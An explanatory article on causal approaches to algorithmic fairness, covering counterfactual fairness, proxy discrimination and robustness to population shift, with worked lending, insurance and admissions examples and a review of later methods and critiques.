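# Counterfactual fairness, proxy discrimination and robustness to demographic shift: which covariates a predictor may use

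## What does a causal graph add to questions of fairness and population change?

Counterfactual fairness and freedom from proxy discrimination are criteria that limit how a predictor, such as a credit score, may use information influenced by race, sex or another protected attribute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask whether a stand-in for group membership, such as a name, influences the prediction. Both teams use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers who study distribution shift also use causal graphs, to choose inputs that keep a predictor accurate when the population changes. Those choices agree with the fairness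 criteria in some cases and conflict with them in others.

### A lender moves to a new city

Suppose a lender predicts default from an applicant's income and postcode, both of which are related to race. The lender has years of records from one city and will soon open in another, where the population is different.

A lender's model that leaves out race can still make predictions that correlate with race, because income, credit score and debt all correlate with it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) also describes the zip code as a strong proxy for race. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Median Household Income Increased for Most Race and Hispanic Origin Groups* (2026) puts median household income for 2020–2024 at $116,503 for Asian households and $55,157 for Black households. But income also bears on whether a person can repay, so the lender has a good reason to consider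 it. The fairness problem is whether the lender may use all of the information in income or only some of it.

The same two covariates cause trouble when the lender moves to a new place. In the District of Columbia the median Black household earns $60,764 and the median non-Hispanic White household $170,201, while in Idaho only about $26,000 separates the highest-earning group from the lowest. Income therefore reveals different things about an applicant's background in different places, and a model fitted in one place may misjudge people in the next. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs such a case. A model fitted in West Virginia without education as an input was 61% accurate in Maryland, while one fitted in West Virginia with education was 70% accurate there. Accuracy also falls in examples that were not constructed to show a loss. In *Who experiences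 large model decay and why?* (2025), a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% of accuracy on average between Nebraska and Louisiana. *Retiring Adult* (2021) tested models from single US states on the other 49 and found the effect of a move on accuracy and on a fairness measure hard to predict.

Race may well influence education, so a lender who makes the West Virginia repair, adding education to gain accuracy in the new city, may also add another causal path from race to the score.

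American lending law deals with fairness and population change separately. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistical credit score may include age but no other protected characteristic. Neutral inputs such as a postcode are unlawful only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to help or harm a protected group. On population change, the rule requires a lender whose score uses age to recheck periodically that the score still predicts, for instance by comparing recent applicants with those on whom the lender validated it. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Two organisations challenged it in court that October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

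### Graphs, equations and interventions

Let A be the protected attribute (here race), X the covariates, Y the outcome (default) and Ŷ the prediction. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. In the lender's graph, an arrow might run from A to income, because some employers discriminate, and another from A to postcode, because housing is segregated. An arrow also runs from income to Y. Income, postcode and default are then descendants of A, which means that arrows lead from A to each of them, either directly or through other variables. Ŷ also has a node, with arrows from the model's inputs.

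An analyst can't infer these arrows from the lender's records alone. A correlation between race and income has no direction, and as Kilbertus and colleagues point out, several causal structures can usually produce the same joint distribution of the data. The graph is therefore an assumption that the analyst has to defend on other grounds.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and from background variables U, unrecorded factors that nothing in the model causes. In an example from Kusner and colleagues that suits the lender, whether a person has a job depends on race and on two background variables, the person's qualifications and the employer's prejudice. The person gets the job if they are qualified and the employer is not prejudiced against their race. Employment in turn affects default. Once the analyst assigns probabilities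 to the background variables, the equations determine the distribution of everything else.

An intervention forces a variable to take a given value. The notation do(A=1) means replacing the equation for A with A=1 and leaving every other equation alone, which removes the arrows into A from the graph. The result can differ from what the lender would see by selecting applicants who already have A=1, since they may differ from other applicants in other ways.

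### A counterfactual in three steps

An intervention describes a whole population. A counterfactual concerns one individual: what would this applicant's income have been, had the applicant belonged to the other group? Take the simplest possible equation,

X = A + U,

where X is income in units of $10,000, A is 0 or 1, and U stands for everything else that affects income. An applicant has A=0 and X=4, an income of $40,000. The calculation runs as follows.

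1. Abduction: infer the background variable from what the lender has observed. Since 4 = 0 + U, this applicant has U=4.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value, A=1.
3. Prediction: work out the other variables from the altered equations and the inferred U. Income becomes X = 1 + 4 = 5, or $50,000.

If the lender refuses everyone who earns less than $45,000, it refuses this applicant but would have accepted the same applicant in the other group. A rule that depended only on U would give the same decision in both cases. Counterfactual fairness formalizes the intuition that the two decisions should match.

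The counterfactual must hold U fixed while X changes. Suppose the lender had instead looked for a real applicant with A=1 and the same $40,000 income. That person has U=3, so the two applicants have equal incomes but different backgrounds. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two such people differs from asking about one person's counterfactual.

U usually cannot be determined exactly from the observations, so abduction yields probabilities. In the employment example, suppose that 60% of people are qualified, a third of employers are prejudiced, and the two are unrelated. Of 100 people in the disfavoured group, 40 are unqualified, 20 are qualified but meet a prejudiced employer, and 40 get the job. If a loan applicant from this group is unemployed, the probability that they are qualified and met a prejudiced employer is 20 in 60, or one third. In the favoured group, the prejudice would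 not have affected them, so the probability that they would have had a job is also one third. An intervention that moves all 100 people into the favoured group gives a different figure, 60%, because it includes the people who already have jobs.

The equations also show what may change in the new city. Suppose that discrimination in pay is worse there, so that X = 2A + U. An applicant with A=1 and an income of $40,000 now has U=2, whereas in the old city the same income meant U=3. If default depends on income itself, the change doesn't harm a model that predicts from income. If default depends on U, for example because U reflects the stability of a person's career, then the same income carries a different risk in each city and the old model's predictions become inaccurate. The old city's records might be consistent with either possibility.

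### Association without causation

Race and default can also be associated because they share a common cause, or confounder, even if neither affects the other. Suppose that half of all applicants come from families in a poor region and half from families in a rich one. Group A=0 makes up 80% of poor-region applicants and 20% of rich-region applicants. Because inherited wealth differs between the regions, 10% of poor-region applicants default and 4% of rich-region applicants do, whichever group they belong to. In the records, group 0 has a default rate of 8.8% and group 1 a rate of 5.2%. But the rate is 7% under both do(A=0) and do(A=1), because setting the group doesn't change anyone's inheritance.

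Kusner and colleagues expect few protected demographic attributes to have unprotected causes, because they would normally count those causes as protected too. For example, a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, so if the child's race is protected, the mother's normally would be as well.

A common cause can hide an effect as well as create a spurious one. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example of a system that decides which teachers to fire. The level of a teacher's pupils at the start of the year should not affect the decision. In rich neighbourhoods the system fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones; in poor neighbourhoods the figures are 1% and 2%. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of each group, because few weak classes are in the rich neighbourhoods, where having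 one raises a teacher's risk of being fired. An intervention that sets the level of every class breaks its link with neighbourhood. The system would then fire 13% of teachers if all classes were weak and about 4.4% if all were strong.

The other way is selection into the data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) represents selection with an extra node in the graph, with arrows into it from every variable that affects whether a case enters the records. The lender's data are selected because it learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent. Suppose each group had 200 past applicants, 100 with steady jobs, of whom 5 would default, and 100 without, of whom 15 would. The true default rate is then 10% in both groups. If the old loan officers lent to everyone in group 1 but only to people with steady jobs in group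 0, the recorded default rate would be 10% for group 1 and 5% for group 0. Group 0 would appear safer because it had been held to a stricter standard.

A model can learn such a pattern through the postcode even if race is not an input. The pattern breaks down once the lender scores people whom the old officers would have turned away. The association from the common cause may also fail in the new city if the mix of families there is different.

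### Unawareness and the three group measures

Most work on fair prediction before 2017 did not use a causal graph. The simplest remedy was to drop A from the inputs, and the main alternatives compared groups statistically. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and to "flag" an applicant means to predict that they will default.

| Requirement | What it asks of the lender | In symbols |
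|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Leave race out of the model's inputs and do nothing else | Ŷ does not take A as an input |
| Demographic parity | Flag the same share of each group | Ŷ ⊥ A |
| Equalized odds | Flag the same share of each group among defaulters, and likewise among repayers | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y |
| Calibration | Ensure that the same prediction goes with the same default rate in each group | Y ⊥ A given Ŷ |

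The three group measures cannot all be met when default rates differ between groups. If both groups received the same predictions, and each prediction corresponded to the same risk in both, the groups would default equally often.

Equalized odds and calibration also conflict. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with 200 defaulters in group 0 and 100 in group 1, and the model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. In group 0 the model flags 160 defaulters and 80 repayers, so 67% of the people it flags default. In group 1 it flags 80 defaulters and 90 repayers, so only 47% default. A flag therefore indicates a different risk of default in each group, which violates calibration. The model also flags 24% of group 0 and 17% of group 1, which violates demographic parity. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang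 and Zhang, 2023) credits two independent proofs with the general result that no two of the three measures are compatible except in special cases. One such case is a perfect predictor, which would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration but is not available to lenders.

Researchers were thus left to argue over which measure to give up. Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that the field might appear to have reached an impasse, which they traced to the measures' shared dependence on only the joint distribution of A, X, Y and Ŷ. Two situations that people would judge very differently can have the same joint distribution. Kusner and colleagues also objected that some definitions can increase discrimination, depending on how the protected attribute is related to the data.

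The two teams turned to causal models independently in 2017. Kusner and colleagues used individual counterfactuals of the kind worked out above, in which race itself is changed. Kilbertus and colleagues thought that individual counterfactuals were delicate and that interventions on race were hard even to conceive of, so they proposed intervening on the proxies instead.

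## What does counterfactual fairness require, and which covariates does it allow?

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if it meets the following condition for every person, where x and a are the person's actual covariates and protected attribute:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The two sides must be equal for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. Both sides condition on the same observations, shown to the right of each bar, because they describe the same person. U denotes that person's background variables, and each probability is taken over the values of U that fit the observations. The expression A←a′ means that the analyst changes A to a′ by the three steps described earlier and runs the predictor on the resulting covariates. On the left, A keeps its actual value, so that side describes the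 prediction the person receives.

The outcome Y does not appear in the condition, so a counterfactually fair predictor need not be accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the extreme example of a predictor that flips a coin. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, describes counterfactual fairness as a constraint on the information a predictor may use. Within that constraint, the analyst can still look for the most accurate predictor.

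The condition also applies to each person separately. A weaker condition would require only that the average prediction be the same under do(A=a) and do(A=a′). Kusner and colleagues rejected it because a predictor could satisfy it while discriminating strongly in favour of half the population and against the other half.

### Covariates that A does not affect

A predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is always counterfactually fair. To prove this, let W be any set of non-descendants, together with the variables that cause them. None of their equations can contain A or a descendant of A, since W would then include a descendant too. Replacing the equation for A therefore does not change them, so for a given U, W has the same value whether A is a or a′. Both sides of the condition use the same probabilities for U, so W and any function of it have the same distribution on both sides.

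The background variables U are non-descendants of A because nothing in the model causes them, so any function of U alone is counterfactually fair. Most methods build on this. An applicant's age is usually a non-descendant too, since race does not affect it, and so are the causes of A. The lender could therefore use a family's region in the earlier example, where region influences both group membership and inherited wealth. If that seems unfair, Kusner and colleagues would say the problem is in the list of protected attributes, not the definition. Silva adds that the definition never requires an analyst to protect the causes of A.

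In the lender example, income and postcode are both descendants of race, so the proof doesn't cover them, but it doesn't rule them out. A predictor may use a descendant if A's overall influence on the prediction cancels. If X = A + U, the predictor X − A uses the descendant X, but forcing A to a new value changes X and the subtracted term by the same amount, so the prediction is always U. Such cancellation has to be designed, and here it requires A itself as an input and the correct equation for X.

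### The red car

The main example in the original paper concerns an insurer that wants to predict a driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe race, A, and the taste for red cars, X, but not aggressiveness, U. In a linear model,

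X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Suppose the insurer leaves out race and regresses Y on X alone. The least-squares coefficient is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

λ = βγVar(U) / (α²Var(A) + β²Var(U)).

Set α = β = γ = 1 and Var(U) = 1, and let half of the drivers have A=0 and half A=1, so that Var(A) = 0.25. The coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Changing a driver's A from 0 to 1 raises X by 1 and the prediction by 0.8, although the driver's accident rate stays the same. Because the regression omits race, its predictions are on average 0.4 too high for drivers with A=1 and 0.4 too low for drivers with A=0, even though the two groups have equal accident rates.

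If the insurer regresses Y on both X and A, the coefficients are γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A. The prediction for any driver is then

(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU.

With the numbers above, this is X − A = U. The prediction doesn't change with A, so it is counterfactually fair. Adding race to the inputs makes the insurer's prediction fairer and also reduces its mean squared error from 0.2 to zero.

The fair predictor treats people of different races differently even if their covariates are the same. If two drivers both have X = 1.5, the one with A = 0 has U = 1.5 and the one with A = 1 has U = 0.5, because part of the second driver's taste for red cars comes from group membership. The first driver therefore pays more. An American lender could not use this method directly, because Regulation B prohibits using race in credit scores.

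### What one more arrow does

The result depends on the absence of any causal path from A to Y. Kusner and colleagues give two examples that add one.

In the first case, X affects Y. A city uses arrest records to estimate crime by neighbourhood. Because housing is segregated, the neighbourhood, X, depends on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, whatever the true rate of offending. In the second case, A affects Y directly. A university predicts success after graduation, and gender-related discrimination affects both the student's academic record and later success.

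The table compares these cases with the red car. All coefficients are 1, including the one on the added arrow, and the groups are of equal size.

| Case | Outcome | Regression on X and A gives | Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | Best fair prediction | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | Y = U | U | 0 | U | 0 |
| Arrow X→Y | Y = U + X | 2U + A | 1 | 2U + 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Arrow A→Y | Y = U + A | U + A | 1 | U + 0.5 | 0.25 |

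(The supplement to the original paper prints other coefficients on U for the last two regressions. They do not follow from its equations, but the conclusion that these regressions are unfair is correct.)

Regression recovers Y perfectly in all three cases. In the last two, the prediction is counterfactually unfair because Y itself depends on A, yet it satisfies equalized odds, as every perfect predictor does. Kusner and colleagues intend this difference. If a person defaults because employers discriminated against them, a lender who correctly predicts the default still passes the discrimination on.

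Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derived the best fair prediction for the general case. The analyst first fits the most accurate predictor, without regard to fairness, and applies it to both the actual person and their counterfactual version. The fair prediction is the average of the two results, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In the last row of the table, a student with A=1 and U=0.5 has an actual prediction of 1.5 and a counterfactual prediction of 0.5, so the fair prediction is 1. The same student with A=0 would also receive a fair prediction of 1.

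For squared error, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A=1] − E[Y | U, A=0])²].

This is zero for the red car and 0.25 in the other two cases. The formula assumes that A and U are independent and that U can be determined exactly from X and A. Under those assumptions, no counterfactually fair predictor can do better. The added error depends on how much A affects the outcome for people with the same background.

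### From a causal model to a predictor

In practice the analyst has to infer U. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, does so as follows.

1. Take the records of A, X and Y, and a causal model chosen in advance.
2. For each person, draw several values of U from the model's probabilities for U, given that person's X and A.
3. Replace each record with several copies, one for each value drawn.
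4. Fit a predictor g to the enlarged data by minimizing a loss such as squared error. Its only inputs are U and the covariates that are not descendants of A.
5. For a new person, average g over the probabilities for U, given that person's X and A.

The analyst uses the protected attribute to infer U in steps 2 and 5, but g does not take it as an input. The analyst uses the outcome Y to fit g but not to infer U, because a lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will default.

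The averaging in step 5 can weaken the guarantee. In the earlier employment example, let g be 1 for qualified people and 0 for the rest. Everyone with a job scores 1. An unemployed person scores 1/3 in the disfavoured group, the probability found earlier, and 0 in the favoured group, where only unqualified people lack jobs. A qualified person whom a prejudiced employer turned away therefore scores 1/3, but would have had a job and scored 1 in the other group. The average that the lender can calculate is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though g is counterfactually fair as a function of the person's true background.

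How much an analyst can infer about U depends on what they assume, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed non-descendants of A. The analyst needs to know only which covariates A affects, but for demographic attributes there may be few usable covariates or none. At Level 2, the analyst uses knowledge of the field to posit unobserved causes of the covariates, such as ability, and infers them with some uncertainty. At Level 3, the analyst posits a full set of equations, typically with additive errors, so that each covariate equals a function of its causes plus a residual. The analyst can then calculate the residuals exactly and use them as inputs. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in X.

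### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from students' entrance examination (LSAT) scores and their grade-point average (GPA) before law school, with race and sex as the protected attributes. They fitted each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

They judged that race and sex influence both LSAT and GPA, so a Level 1 predictor had nothing to use. For Level 2, they supposed that each student has a level of "knowledge", independent of race and sex, and that all three affect LSAT, GPA and first-year grades. They inferred knowledge from the data and predicted grades from it alone. For Level 3, they regressed LSAT and GPA separately on race and sex and predicted grades from the residuals, which measure how far each student scored above or below what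 race and sex would predict. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

| Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|
| LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| LSAT and GPA (unawareness) | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residuals of LSAT and GPA (Level 3) | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than those of the predictor that uses all the inputs. That predictor has an advantage because race and sex also affect first-year grades in the team's model, as in the last row of the earlier table.

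The study's check on fairness is weaker evidence than its figures for accuracy. The team assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to generate students with their original and altered race or sex. Predictions from the full set of inputs shifted when race changed, and those from LSAT and GPA alone shifted less. Neither moved much with sex, which had little effect on the two scores in the fitted model. Since the model that generated the students assumes knowledge is independent of race, the check could not show whether this is true in reality. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually test causal methods on such simulations, and that the purpose was to see how the predictors behave with limited data.

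### Reducing the loss of accuracy

Some of the accuracy lost in the law-school study was avoidable, because a predictor that uses only latent knowledge discards the other information in LSAT and GPA. Zhou and colleagues averaged actual and counterfactual predictions on data simulated from the same survey, with gender as the protected attribute, and achieved a lower error and a smaller effect of gender than the latent-variable method.

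Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, correct an existing model's predictions without retraining it. Among students with the same latent ability, they rank each student within their race by original prediction, then replace that prediction with the average across races of the predictions at that rank. On data on Black and White law students, this gave an RMSE 5.4% above that of the unconstrained model, compared with 8.6% when predicting from latent knowledge alone. The correction left less than 1% of the original unfairness, though predicting from latent knowledge alone left even less.

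Part of this improvement comes from a looser definition of a counterfactual. The method holds a student's ability fixed but redraws the other chance influences on their scores, such as a distraction during homework, so the counterfactual student doesn't have exactly the same background. The method also needs a lot of data. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the squared distance from the ideal fair predictor shrinks no faster than the cube root of the sample size grows, so halving it takes about eight times as many records.

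They also let the analyst choose how much unfairness to tolerate. If a quarter of the original unfairness may remain, the best predictor is an equal mixture of the unconstrained and fair ones, which removes three quarters of the squared error that fairness adds. For a lender whose fair model is too inaccurate to use, such a mixture could be better than abandoning the criterion.

The most successful method in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) brought the effect of gender on predictions close to zero with little loss of accuracy. Another method fits a model to the original covariates but makes predictions from adjusted ones. This mismatch left its predictions counterfactually unfair.

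In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) found that enforcing causal fairness almost always reduced accuracy on a range of real datasets. However, their constraint is stricter than counterfactual fairness because it requires A to have no effect along any path, even if the effects would cancel out. It would rule out the red-car predictor X − A, in which a direct effect of −1 offsets an effect of +1 through X. The accuracy losses they report may therefore overstate the loss from counterfactual fairness.

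Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, question how researchers measure the loss. They propose scoring predictors on the outcomes people would have in a world where A has no effect on Y. In the university example, the fair prediction U + 0.5 has an added error of 0.25 on actual outcomes, but no error in a world where everyone's outcome is U + 0.5. On simulated data and American mortgage records, they adjusted the data to approximate such a world and found that fairness no longer reduced accuracy. They justify that world's equal default rates by assuming that actual differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and biased data. The argument is persuasive for arrests, which are a poor measure of crime, but less so for loans, since a lender loses money when a borrower defaults.

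All of these methods need some causal knowledge. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) designed *FairPFN* to spare the user from supplying it. They trained a neural network on about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a binary protected attribute, A, that nothing else in the model causes. For each model, they generated ordinary data and a second set of outcomes with the arrows out of A removed, and trained the network to predict the second from the first. A user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute. But several causal structures can fit the same records, so which one the network's predictions reflect depends on the artificial models used in training. The method still relies on causal assumptions, and they are harder for a user to inspect.

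### Do fair decisions make everyone worse off?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection, which concerns decisions rather than predictions. For example, a college might have places for a fixed share of its applicants and see only their race and test score. Its officers value each admission by the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. They disagree only about the size of the bonus, which may be zero. A policy is strongly Pareto-dominated if there is another policy that uses no more places and that every officer prefers.

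Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactually fair policies are dominated in this sense for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactuals, meaning that a distribution chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must admit the applicants above a cutoff set for each group. The fairness condition determines how the cutoffs relate to one another, and the number of places fixes their level, so at most one policy could be both fair and undominated. A slight change in the distribution can then make that policy unfair.

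They also simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their academic preparation and test scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, whatever their score. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

The employment example shows where the lottery comes from. Suppose a lender sees only race and employment, and approves employed people in the favoured group at the highest rate. A third of them would have met a prejudiced employer and been unemployed had they been in the disfavoured group. Fairness therefore requires their approval rate to equal two thirds of the rate for employed people in the disfavoured group plus one third of the rate for unemployed people in that group. Since neither of those rates can exceed the highest rate, both must equal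 it. Two thirds of the unemployed people in the disfavoured group would also have been unemployed in the favoured group, so by the same reasoning unemployed people in the favoured group must have the highest rate too. Everyone therefore has the same chance of a loan. If the lender also knew applicants' ages, it could vary the chance by age, but not by employment.

The theorem assumes that people with the same actual score would have had a range of scores in the other group. If race instead shifted everyone's score by the same amount c, a college could admit by test score with cutoffs that differed by c between racial groups, and the policy would be counterfactually fair. The red-car equation, X = αA + βU, describes this situation. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that vary between people. An analyst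 who uses residuals therefore avoids the lottery by assuming a uniform effect, and has to defend that assumption.

The theorem also applies only to admissions officers who care about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence an admission might accept having fewer students graduate to prevent it. The objection is strongest against people who support counterfactual fairness because they expect it to benefit the disadvantaged group.

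Silva defends the criterion by separating predictions from decisions, while conceding that the original paper's abstract blurs the two. A college could predict applicants' success fairly and then set a minimum intake of students from a particular background. This answers the objection for predictions. But if the college sets the minimum by race, its final decisions are no longer counterfactually fair, so the criterion cannot be the only rule for admissions. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop it as a constraint. They prefer to state the value of diversity openly and choose the policy with the best expected results, though they acknowledge that it would be difficult to estimate those results and agree on the values.

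A fair prediction may also fail to help the person who receives it. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to default, and a loan could leave that owner in debt. Silva answers that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair score. Public or charitable funds could reduce what the borrowers stand to lose.

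## What is proxy discrimination, and how can a predictor avoid it?

Kilbertus and colleagues separate the protected attribute from its proxies, which are observable stand-ins such as a person's name, appearance or home language. They do this to avoid having to imagine a change of race. A researcher can instead change the name on a loan application and leave the rest of the form alone. Records of race are also often imperfect, so a lender that thinks it is using race may be using a proxy.

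Formally, a proxy P is any descendant of A that the analyst labels as one. Kilbertus and colleagues intend the label for variables that are clearly defined, strongly correlated with A and, in the analyst's view, irrelevant to the prediction. The analyst may also label a descendant of A as a resolving variable, which means accepting A's influence on it as non-discriminatory. The lender might call postcode a proxy and income a resolving variable. Neither label follows from the graph, which shows only that race affects both.

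### The sceptical view and the Berkeley admissions

The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Peter Bickel and colleagues showed in 1975 that women applied more often to the competitive departments, and that after adjusting for department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men. In an invented example, one department accepts 60% of men and 62% of women, and another accepts 20% of men and 22% of women. If 80% of the men but only 20% of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university accepts 52% of men and 30% of women.

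Judea Pearl argued that the case should be judged by the direct effect of gender on the decision, meaning the effect that does not run through the choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues generalize this argument by treating department as a resolving variable. They say that a non-resolving variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if there is a directed path to it from the protected attribute A that does not pass through a resolving variable. Under this definition, gender may affect the decision through department but not directly.

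They call this the sceptical view, because every path from A to the prediction is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. If the analyst accepts no resolving variables, no directed path may run from A to Ŷ, which gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity. The two can differ. A lender that scores people by their family's region, in the earlier example, would give the two groups different average scores, but race does not affect region, so there is no unresolved discrimination. If the outcome Y is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalized odds. (Statistics on A, X, Y and Ŷ cannot in general settle whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.)

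Whether a disparity counts as discrimination depends heavily on the labels. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from mathematics would not accept department as a resolving variable and would see the same admissions figures as evidence of discrimination. A label also applies to a whole variable. Income reflects both what a person can repay and how employers have treated them, and a lender that labels it as resolving accepts both. The alternative is to judge each path separately, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider this tedious in practice and think the two labels cover most cases that matter.

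### The benevolent view

The benevolent view instead allows every path from A to the prediction unless it passes through a proxy. The argument for this is that A may influence so much of the graph that ruling out all but a few approved variables would leave little to predict with. The views differ most over covariates labelled neither as approved nor as proxies. If race affects applicants' savings and the lender has not labelled savings, a sceptic would keep that influence out of the score and a benevolent analyst would let it in.

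A variable exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path from A reaches it through a proxy and it is not itself a proxy. Suppose people earn more in neighbourhoods where jobs are easy to reach. Race then affects income through postcode, so income exhibits potential proxy discrimination, and so does any score that uses income. The discrimination is only potential because the score might also use postcode directly, in a way that cancels the influence through income.

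To define actual proxy discrimination, Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy. A predictor exhibits none if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P=p′)).

In the lender's case, the distribution of scores must be the same whether everyone lives in one postcode or everyone lives in another. When the postcode changes, incomes must also change as the causal model predicts, so editing only the postcode on each form is not enough.

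The lender can meet this condition by leaving the proxy out of the inputs if no directed path runs from the proxy to any covariate the predictor uses. Forcing the proxy to a new value then changes none of the inputs, so it cannot change the prediction. An applicant's name may be such a proxy if it affects nothing else on the form. But if employers screen job applications by name, the name affects income, and a score based on income exhibits proxy discrimination even though the lender never sees the name.

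### Cancelling the proxy's influence

Where the proxy does affect a covariate, the predictor can take the proxy as an input and use it to offset that effect. In the main example, A affects both P and X, and P also affects X:

P = α_P A + U_P and X = α_X A + βP + U_X,

where A and the two background variables are independent of one another. For the lender, let P measure how easily people in the applicant's postcode can reach jobs, and let X be income. The lender wants a linear score, Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_X X. The procedure has four steps.

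1. Intervene on the proxy. Replace its equation with P = p, which removes the arrow from A to P. Income becomes X = α_X A + βp + U_X.
2. Substitute this into the score, collecting the terms in p: Ŷ = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + U_X).
3. Require the distribution of Ŷ to be the same for every p. The intervention does not change A or U_X, so the coefficient on p must be zero, which gives λ_P = −λ_X β.
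4. Fit what remains. The score is now Ŷ = λ(X − βP), and the lender chooses λ to make the score as accurate as possible on its records.

If all the coefficients in the two equations are 1 and income X is measured in units of $10,000, an applicant who earns $50,000 in a well-connected postcode (P = 2) has X − P = 3. An applicant who earns $40,000 in a badly connected postcode (P = 0) has X − P = 4. The second applicant's value is higher because $20,000 of the first applicant's income is due to the neighbourhood.

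The adjusted income equals A + U_X, so it still depends on race. If employers pay one group less, the adjustment leaves that difference in the score, because the path from race to income that bypasses postcode contains no proxy. This is the intended result on the benevolent view.

### Why regressing on the proxy goes wrong

The lender still has to find β. The right quantity to subtract from each applicant's income is E[X|do(P)], the average income that would result from placing everyone in a given type of postcode. Statisticians often "regress out" an unwanted variable by subtracting E[X|P] instead, which here is the average income observed in each type of postcode. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that this fails when A affects both the proxy and the covariate.

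We can calculate the size of the mistake in an example. The coefficients stay at 1, half of the applicants have A = 1, U_P is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U_X averages 3. Everyone in a postcode with P = 0 then has A = 0, and everyone with P = 2 has A = 1. Observed average income rises by 1.5 for each one-unit increase in P. Access to jobs causes 1.0 of that, and the other 0.5 arises because better-connected postcodes contain more people from the group that employers pay more. The table shows averages and leaves constants out of the adjustments.

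| Quantity used in the score | Applicants who live at P = 0 | Applicants who live at P = 2 | Everyone set to P = 0 | Everyone set to P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (postcode left out) | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| X − P (subtracting the causal effect) | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| X − 1.5P (subtracting the observed average) | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Subtracting the observed average makes the postcodes look equal in the records, but it removes more than the postcode contributed. A person who moved from the worst-connected type of postcode to the best would earn $20,000 more, but the adjustment would subtract $30,000 more. The move would not change X − P. The average of X − P still varies between postcodes because their racial composition differs, and the definition of proxy discrimination allows this.

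If race affects income only through postcode, the two expectations agree and the lender needs only ordinary records of P, X and Y. Otherwise, the lender has to separate the effect of postcode from the effect of race. In this model, a regression of income on both postcode and race recovers β, so the lender would need data on race to build the score, but not to use it. If postcode and income have other common causes that nobody recorded, this regression doesn't recover β either. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that economists often estimate such effects with instrumental variables, which here would be variables that change postcode and affect income only through it.

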